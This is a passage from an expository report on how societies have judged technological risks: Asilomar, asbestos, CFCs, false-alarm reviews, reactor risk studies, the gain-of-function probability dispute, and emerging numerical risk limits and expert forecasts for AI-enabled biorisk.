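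The most original safeguard was to use bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, which would be much less dangerous if a worker's mistake let them past the physical barriers. Berg and colleagues expected such strains, once tested, to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". They also listed what was still unknown, including how long ordinary laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. They recommended stricter precautions at the start and regular reassessment, without waiting for the answers.

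The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976. Evidence then accumulated that the hazards were smaller than feared. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The guidelines remain the benchmark for biosafety, according to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024).

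### Two readings of Asilomar

On the favourable reading, scientists noticed a possible hazard before anyone was hurt, paused briefly, and then worked under rules that they loosened as they learned more. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism escaping a laboratory, and the rules do not seem to have held back the industry. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT, and later passed its own ordinance. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local regulation around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate there.

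The lack of accidents, however, may mean that containment worked or that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. Later evidence favours the second explanation for routine work, which would make the early restrictions partly a false alarm, though one that did fairly little harm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted raising it. But in 1975 nobody had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules, and the pause gave people time to start collecting it.

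Critics object more to what the Asilomar conference left out. Its organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, came into effect a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The epidemic that the organisers prepared for did not happen, but the Soviet Union, after joining the treaty, used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

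The public also had concerns that laboratory containment measures, such as air locks and weakened bacteria, could not address. *A Controversy On Tape* reports that people asked whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to engineering human beings. In 1975, the *New York Times* linked the research to the old idea of breeding "armies of obedient slaves", as quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

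Some of the fiftieth-anniversary reassessments focus on who made the rules. A 2025 article in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of self-regulation, in which scientists secure public trust by governing themselves. The model has an obvious conflict of interest, since the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments. The lawyers' warning suggests that the model appealed to scientists partly because it kept outsiders away.

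The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to correct some of these omissions. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that more than 300 people attended, including regulators, social scientists, artists and journalists, and that biological weapons were on the agenda. Participants broadly agreed on red lines around weapons research and mirror life, according to the campaign group Biosafety Now.

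The 1975 approach also has a technical limit when applied to mirror life. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala told NPR (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) that the original participants were discussing how to combine properties of different organisms, which is very different from building something that does not exist in nature. Biologists in 1975 could start with the known behaviour of the organisms they were combining and ask what the new DNA might change, but a mirror bacterium would have no natural relative to start from.

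### Warnings that people ignored

Asilomar is unusual because people acted before any harm was visible. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 cases, and in most of them people did not act until harm was visible. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. It asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regulators did, what the consequences were and what others could learn.

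Most authors in the first volume had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote about the ozone layer, had helped discover the hole in it. The European Environment Agency disclosed this involvement and asked authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time. Its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, and disputed ones such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. The editors chose these with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The selection therefore reflects the judgement of people whose careers centre on such hazards.

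The asbestos case shows how long regulators can take to act on a warning. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British regulators acted only after a government study found lung disease in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. The resulting 1931 rules controlled dust in parts of manufacturing but did not cover the builders and insulators who used the product, and officials had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. Britain and the EU banned all asbestos in 1998–99, a century after Deane's report. By then, researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in western Europe over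 the following 35 years.

Gee and Greenberg identify two errors that helped keep asbestos in use. Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually reducing their dust. Companies could therefore blame deaths on old conditions and say that current ones were safe, which nobody could disprove for decades. Workers also pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the factory's annual party, overlooking those who had died. Gee and Greenberg call this second error the "pensioners' party fallacy".

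The response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, was much faster. In 1974, chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and until then people did not know that such damage was possible. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* treats the preceding decades as a case of ignorance, though it adds that the gases' novelty and persistence were warning signs. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977. Farman and colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production. Ministers meeting in Brussels accepted a full phase-out in 1989. But Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". The researchers who discovered the hole had found it by chance while studying something else.

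### The review of alleged false alarms

All 14 cases in the first volume were hazards that people had wrongly treated as harmless. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume tried to fill this gap. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites, supplemented the search with interviews, and found 88 alleged false alarms.

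The reviewers upheld a claim of a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific assessments where they could, then national ones, then journal articles. They upheld four of the 88 claims. Their full list of cases breaks down as follows.

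| Verdict | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 32 | Evidence remained uncertain or disputed | Genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| No regulation | 11 | People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics considered only some of the possible harms | Nuclear power |
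| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Passed both parts of the test | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind these cancers did not apply to humans. American regulators were slow to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria, even though repeated reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Two other false alarms were overreactions to natural outbreaks. In 1971, for example, the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra maize planting because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

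In 1976, twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base caught a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the government eventually paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea.

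Only two of the four false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation, involved restrictions on a product. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. They add that the four they found had some benefits. For instance, the saccharin scare encouraged the development of other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme led to a national system for tracking disease.

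Critics think the review counted too few false alarms. Its original version was *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) replied that the review had labelled uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox's examples include treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. The review's list partly supports this complaint. For example, it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

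The standard of proof also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Because it is so hard to show that something is harmless, a mistaken restriction can remain classed as unresolved indefinitely. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms would still be few.

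A related complaint is that the project undercounts the harm caused by caution. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, objected in a commentary on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. The group wrongly said the review had classed the MMR vaccine as unresolved, but its broader point holds. Fewer British parents vaccinated their children after the MMR scare, and a count of mistaken regulations leaves out this harm.

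The costs of regulation are also hard to measure. The US National Academies observe that the case for deliberately cautious risk estimates assumes that acting on them diverts few resources from other needs and creates no significant new risks. Hansen and Tickner found no complete estimate of the costs of delaying food irradiation. They suggest that the delay had little impact on consumers because better hygiene could also make food safer, but producers may not have improved their hygiene. Other needless restrictions may have delayed useful products that nobody now counts.

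### What case histories cannot show

Only four of the 88 claims held up, but this does not show that precaution is mistaken less than 5% of the time. Critics happened to write about these 88 cases, and nobody knows how many precautionary decisions they came from. The list omits the recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, although the NIH relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear. Comparing the four with the many ignored hazards in the two volumes is also unreliable, since the editors chose those hazards because the harm was already well established.

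Choosing cases by their outcome distorts how useful warnings appear. Suppose that scientists issue 1,000 credible warnings, 50 of which are correct, and that regulators ignore them all. Historians who study the 50 resulting disasters will find an ignored warning behind every one. But a regulator who had acted on every warning would have restricted 950 harmless products to stop 50 harmful ones. That could still be worthwhile if each disaster did more than 19 times as much harm as a needless restriction. Case histories don't provide the numbers for this calculation, because people tend to forget warnings that they ignored without consequence. Leaving out the harmless products exaggerates the danger of ignoring a warning, whereas asbestos workers underestimated their danger because they saw the healthy pensioners and not the workers who had died.

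As with ethical foresight, a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. The European Environment Agency mentions the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000, as a possible false alarm. But programmers spent years fixing the fault, so the lack of serious failures could mean either that their work succeeded or that there was little to prevent. A model can sometimes estimate how much harm was prevented. According to United Nations figures cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action on CFCs since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. No one can observe cases that didn't occur, so the figures depend on a calculation of what would have happened without the action.

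Restrictions can also hide false alarms, because if a ban ends interest in a product, researchers have less reason to find out whether it was safe. Hansen and Tickner observe that regulation prompted much research in all four of their confirmed cases. But they could not have confirmed the cases without that research, so those cases are weak evidence of what usually happens after a restriction.

Researchers could do a better study by listing every warning about new technologies published in a given year, without looking at the outcomes, and then following each one. This would show how often warnings were right and how often regulators acted on them, though it still couldn't show what would have happened if regulators had chosen differently.

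### Why people heeded some warnings

Whether people act on a warning depends on more than the evidence behind it. President Ford announced the swine flu programme about two months after a dozen soldiers fell ill. After a study found disease in two-thirds of long-serving asbestos workers, regulation still left out most users of the material for decades. A lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information, according to the preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*.

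The response to a warning depended heavily on who would lose from action and who would suffer from delay. Asbestos companies kept the profits while workers, their families and insurers bore most of the losses. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and for some uses much earlier, but industry cartels slowed their spread. With swine flu, a politician who did nothing risked being blamed for a pandemic, while the vaccine seemed cheap and safe. Regulators have less reason to act on a hazard that develops slowly. Hansen and Tickner cite research suggesting that agencies avoid acknowledging a harm because the public will then expect them to act and may ask why they did not do so sooner.

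It also helped when the people raising the alarm could act on it themselves. The biologists who called for the 1974 pause ran the affected laboratories and had no products on the market. Containment then let them continue most of their work. Lucy Deane, by contrast, could only report what she saw in the factories.

Frontier AI developers, unlike those biologists, already have products to sell. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Few signatories controlled such training, and the leading companies continued.

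## Numerical risk models and expert forecasts

Case histories cover only harm that has already happened, but a regulator deciding whether to license a new reactor or laboratory needs an estimate for accidents that have not yet occurred. Engineers produce this estimate using probabilistic risk assessment. They split the accident into smaller events that happen often enough to measure, such as the pump failures that could contribute to a reactor meltdown. They then combine the probabilities of these events into a probability for the whole accident, and estimate the damage it would do.

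### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree traces the ways an accident could unfold from a first fault. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking in any year. If it breaks, emergency cooling either works or fails. If emergency cooling fails, the fuel melts, and the surrounding building either holds the radioactivity in or leaks. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path. If emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the building leaks after one melt in ten, the chance of a release by this path is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million a year. Analysts then add the probabilities of all the paths that end in a release to get the total chance of one.

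Analysts use a fault tree to calculate numbers such as the one in 100 for emergency cooling. They start with the failed system and work backwards through the possible causes until they reach events whose frequency is known from past records, such as a type of valve sticking or an operator skipping a step. They add the probabilities when any one of several faults would be enough to cause the failure, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small, and multiply them when two faults must happen together.

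Multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if analysts overlook a shared cause. Two backup pumps that each fail one time in 100 would fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures were unrelated. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic servicing them incorrectly, they fail together about one time in 1,000, ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and overlooking such failures ruined some of the first attempts to calculate reactor risk.

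*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes several of these attempts. In 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the chance of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors, but concluded within months that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. In the mid-1960s, a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials recognised that the contractor had not dealt properly with common-cause failures, and they never published the report that the estimate was meant to support.

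### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full assessment. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one melt every 200 years for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. According to the study, most melts would kill nobody, and the yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 people or more was one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite strike. The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

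Members of Congress complained that the summary made these results look more certain than they were, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised event trees and fault trees as the best tools available, provided there was enough data. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds. The data were often thin, nobody could quantify common-cause failures well, and some of the statistics were questionable. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told Congress that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

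Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis explained that his group was sure only about the uncertainty and had no reason to think the study had either overstated or understated the risk. Many people had nevertheless taken the group's findings to mean that reactors were more dangerous than the study had claimed. A risk estimate can also be too high and too confident at once. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, while its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

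Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and probably for around 400 by the time of the accident. If the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, though it could also have been bad luck. The study covered a different reactor design and did not include this sequence of events, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed.

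### How small yearly risks add up

Probabilities that look negligible for one laboratory in one year can become large across many laboratories and years. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 laboratories work with a dangerous virus for ten years, and that each has a 0.2% chance per year of letting it escape. That makes 200 laboratory-years. The chance that one of them passes without an escape is 0.998, so the chance of at least one escape overall is

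1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

If only a tenth of escapes spread, the chance of an outbreak is 0.02% per laboratory-year and about 4% over the whole period.

| Yearly chance of escape per laboratory | Share of escapes that spread | Chance of at least one escape | Chance of at least one outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 10 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.02% | 1 in 10 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 1 in 100 | 33% | 0.4% |

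A tenfold error in one input produces a roughly tenfold error in the answer, so an analyst who is unsure of both inputs by a factor of ten could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Different situations can also give the same outbreak risk. Laboratories in the second row rarely release a pathogen, while those in the third release one often but it seldom spreads. These situations need different remedies, but a single risk figure would hide the difference.

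The calculation also assumes that every laboratory is equally careful and that accidents are unrelated. If many laboratories bought the same defective equipment, escapes would come in clusters.

### The gain-of-function dispute

In gain-of-function research, biologists change a pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn what natural strains might become. The debate over whether such work on influenza was safe included an unusually direct disagreement over numbers. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US government, quotes a comparison by Daniel Rozell. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year, with a death toll between 2 million and 1.4 billion. Using the same data, the virologist Ron Fouchier, who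 had led some of the most disputed experiments, calculated that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years.

Even the lowest of the critics' estimates is over three million times Fouchier's. Most of the gap comes from two inputs.

| | Fouchier | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infections per laboratory-year | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | About 1 in 33,000 (implied by his other figures) | 5% to 60% |
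| Pandemics per laboratory-year | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

The critics based their infection rate on American records of high-containment laboratories in general. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier warned of pitfalls in such estimates. His own figure allowed for the extra precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) found that the two rates differed by a factor of 2,000. Fouchier objected in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified how to adjust the general rate for those precautions, and called this the key challenge in the debate.

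The objection is fair, since a very careful laboratory should do better than average. But nobody has observed enough laboratories of this kind to confirm Fouchier's figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, use a standard statistical rule to show that a record without infections proves little. If the yearly chance of an infection is *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so any rate from zero up to 3/*n* remains plausible. A thousand laboratory-years without an infection are compatible with a yearly rate as high as 0.3%. Supporting a rate of one in a million by observation alone would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection.

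The records are also incomplete. Laboratories in the United States sent the government 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that high-containment laboratories in several other countries had infections too, and that laboratories almost everywhere under-report them.

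Estimates of the chance that an infection in the community becomes a pandemic also vary widely. Klotz collected published ranges of 5% to 60%, 5% to 15% and 1% to 30%. These ranges apply when an infected worker goes home without anyone noticing the infection. The chance would be lower for a laboratory that quickly detects and isolates infected staff, though how much lower depends on how often detection fails.

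The two sides also assessed different things. Fouchier calculated the risk from one laboratory. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, assessed a moderately sized research programme and found a substantial risk to human life even on optimistic assumptions. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were doing one disputed kind of influenza research by 2017. A funder deciding on a single grant might reasonably consider only the risk from that laboratory, but a government setting policy has to consider the combined risk from all of them.

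### The Gryphon assessment

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research and asked for a more thorough assessment. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to carry it out. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the contract was worth $1.1 million and that the resulting report was 1,001 pages long. The assessment informed *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016), in which the NSABB, a federal advisory board on biosecurity, proposed how to judge future experiments.

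In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), the firm's principal investigator, describes a chain of three models. The first used fault trees to estimate how often an accident would infect someone outside containment. The second simulated the spread of each infection from person to person to estimate whether it would die out or escape local control. The third estimated illness and deaths if the disease spread around the world. The analysts entered many inputs as ranges and ran the calculation repeatedly with different values (Monte Carlo simulation), so the results were also ranges.

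Gryphon avoided part of the earlier dispute by estimating relative risks. It compared work on modified pathogens with work on the natural strains, and it compared pathogens with each other. Work on pandemic influenza, for example, was about a tenth as likely to cause a laboratory infection as work on seasonal influenza, with a range of 0.07 to 0.15, because laboratories handle the pandemic strains under stricter containment. That range is narrow for a field in which the absolute estimates differ by millions.

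Casagrande reported that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Only some modifications raised the risk considerably. Deliberate releases were much harder to model, so the analysts instead calculated that one covert infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would match the accident risk. Because thefts and similar incidents had happened before, they concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

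The models could not make up for all the missing evidence. Casagrande warned that nobody can predict an epidemic among people from a result in animals or cells. Also, only the researchers who did the experiments knew how often they did them and under what conditions, so the analysts had to get this information from people with an interest in the answer.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later used Gryphon's work to estimate the absolute risk that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic, putting it at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It doubled this range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, and the range does not include the chance that the added assumptions are wrong.

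### When the model itself may be wrong

The gap between Fouchier and his critics is an example of a general problem with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

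P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

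Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is at the low end of that range, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws into those in theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he calculated the age of the Earth, because he didn't know about radioactive heating. The designers of the hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected it to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. They underestimated the force, which was 15 million tonnes, because their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium. The gain-of-function comparison quoted above contains a calculation error. Rozell gives the expected deaths per laboratory-year as 2,000 to 1.4 million, but the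 lowest probability multiplied by the lowest death toll is only 200.

The main case is particle physics, where critics feared that colliders might produce something that would destroy the Earth. One analysis put the yearly risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would add up to a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Five years after the collider started, two other researchers did find a flaw. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The researchers repaired the argument and got an even lower risk. For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that someone has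 made a mistake is so much greater that the exact figure hardly matters.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake in a risk estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, while it could be far higher. They also consider whether their argument implies that no action is acceptable, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that without any plausible way for the pencil to do so, *not* dropping it is equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

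The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use for the collider. The number depends on how plausible the danger was to begin with, because a flawed safety argument doesn't make something dangerous. The formula shows that a tiny risk estimate deserves little trust, but it can't be used to calculate a better estimate without a value for P(X|not A).

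Past laboratory infections give some basis for choosing what risk of a laboratory escape to assume if a calculation is flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is flawed, and that if it is, the critics' lowest estimate of 0.01% a year is right. The risk is then about one in 10 million a year, some 3,300 times his figure. Doubts about the critics' estimate have much less effect, since even someone who thought it 90% likely to be completely wrong would reduce it only tenfold. An outsider who can't tell which side is right should therefore end up much closer to the critics.

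Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to make such estimates more trustworthy. Independent teams can repeat the calculation, and a second group can look for flaws in it. Several unrelated arguments for the same conclusion also help, because the conclusion would be wrong only if all of them failed. CERN's later safety analysis used two such arguments, first that any black holes would evaporate and then that they would be harmless even if they did not. Researchers can also test a model on smaller and more common accidents. For example, a model that predicts how often laboratory escapes cause pandemics should also predict how often workers report spills.

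### Risk models and numerical limits for AI

Estimates for AI are seldom small enough for this argument to change them much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that when a decision can't be avoided, rough expert judgement is the only option. It is hard to find any good evidence for the inputs.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a company with malicious software, and divide each into steps. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, then use a given model's test scores to judge how much the model would change that rate. Finally, they combine the steps into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In a related approach, Rodriguez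 and colleagues looked for the most expensive steps in an attack and estimated how much AI lowers their cost.

A numerical risk model requires estimates of both the number of attempts and the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups attempt a certain attack each year and 1% succeed, so there is one success a year. If AI doubles the success rate and also leads another 50 groups to try, there will be three successes a year. Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with what they had before, can help estimate the success rate. They don't measure how many more groups will try, which depends on motives and opportunities outside the laboratory.

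For now, experts also have to convert test scores into probabilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a Delphi survey, which polls experts anonymously over several rounds. The survey might ask which security task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. Completing that task would then indicate a specific increase in risk, which ordinary test scores don't, but the link between the task and the risk is only as reliable as the experts' guesses.

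Campos and colleagues want developers to start from a numerical limit on risk, which, unlike a capability threshold, defines how much harm is acceptable and with what probability. Developers would then set measurable targets for dangerous abilities and for safeguards. A more capable model would need stronger safeguards to stay within the limit, and a developer that could not make them strong enough would have to stop.

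As an example of a risk limit, Campos and colleagues give "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is 65%. The chance would also be 65% in a single year if the limit applied separately to ten models with unrelated risks. A useful limit therefore has to specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit through a democratic process, as regulators do in aviation. In early 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit even for itself.

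A year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that the field was still at an early stage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate risks and leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements to the model, but companies often leave none. Some harms, such as discrimination, also lack a meaningful unit, so a precise-looking score can make a guess seem like a measurement.

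### A forecast overtaken within months

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. It fell back to about 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

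Most participants expected AI to reach that level on the test after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, which runs the test, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. This was at least five years earlier than most participants expected, and it happened before or soon after the forecasts were made.

This shows that specialists in biology and skilled forecasters can badly underestimate the pace of AI. Their forecast of a fivefold increase in risk could still be right, because it concerned what would follow from the ability, whenever it arrived. But the timing error makes that forecast harder to interpret. People who pictured a model of the 2030s may also have imagined better laboratory tools and wider access to them, and might have given a lower figure for the same test score in 2025. Others might have raised all their estimates if they had learned how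 quickly AI was improving. A model that passes the test also may not be able to help someone carry out an attack.

Nobody will be able to check the risk forecasts soon. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%, and at 1.5% a year it is still 86%. A decade without one would therefore barely help anyone decide between the two forecasts. Forecasters can learn from their predictions of test scores, which can be checked within months, but being good at predicting scores may not make someone good at predicting epidemics.

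### What doubtful numbers are good for

After the NRC disowned its overall risk figure in 1979, its staff could still use the estimates to compare alternative designs or rank possible accidents, as long as the things compared were similar enough and the numbers were not the main basis for a decision. Such comparisons are often still valid when an error makes the absolute estimates unreliable. In the laboratory example, halving the escape rate roughly halves the chance of an outbreak, whether one escape in ten spreads or one in 100. The comparison fails if the error affects one option more than the other. For instance, a model that ignores common-cause failures will underestimate the risk of a design with five identical pumps more than that of a design with two different kinds.

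A wide range can also settle a decision. If a government would accept no more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic, the range of 0.002% to 0.1% drawn from Gryphon's work lies entirely above the limit, so narrowing it would not change the decision. If the limit fell inside the range, analysts could use the model to find which input to study first. In the influenza dispute, that would mean measuring how far extra precautions reduce infections and how often laboratories fail to notice infections. The extent of the disagreement about these two inputs would have been hard to see before both sides published their numbers.

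The Reactor Safety Study's most useful finding was a comparison of this kind. The study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, which designers had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak through a valve that had stuck open.

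## Laboratory tests of AI systems and trials with human users

A numerical risk model requires an estimate of how much an AI system would help an attacker, which developers usually try to get from laboratory tests. To infer harm from a test score, they have to establish which questions the system can answer correctly, what it helps a person do, and what a malicious person would then achieve. In biology, success at one of these steps may not lead to success at the next. For example, a system may be able to solve a laboratory problem that its user cannot describe to it.

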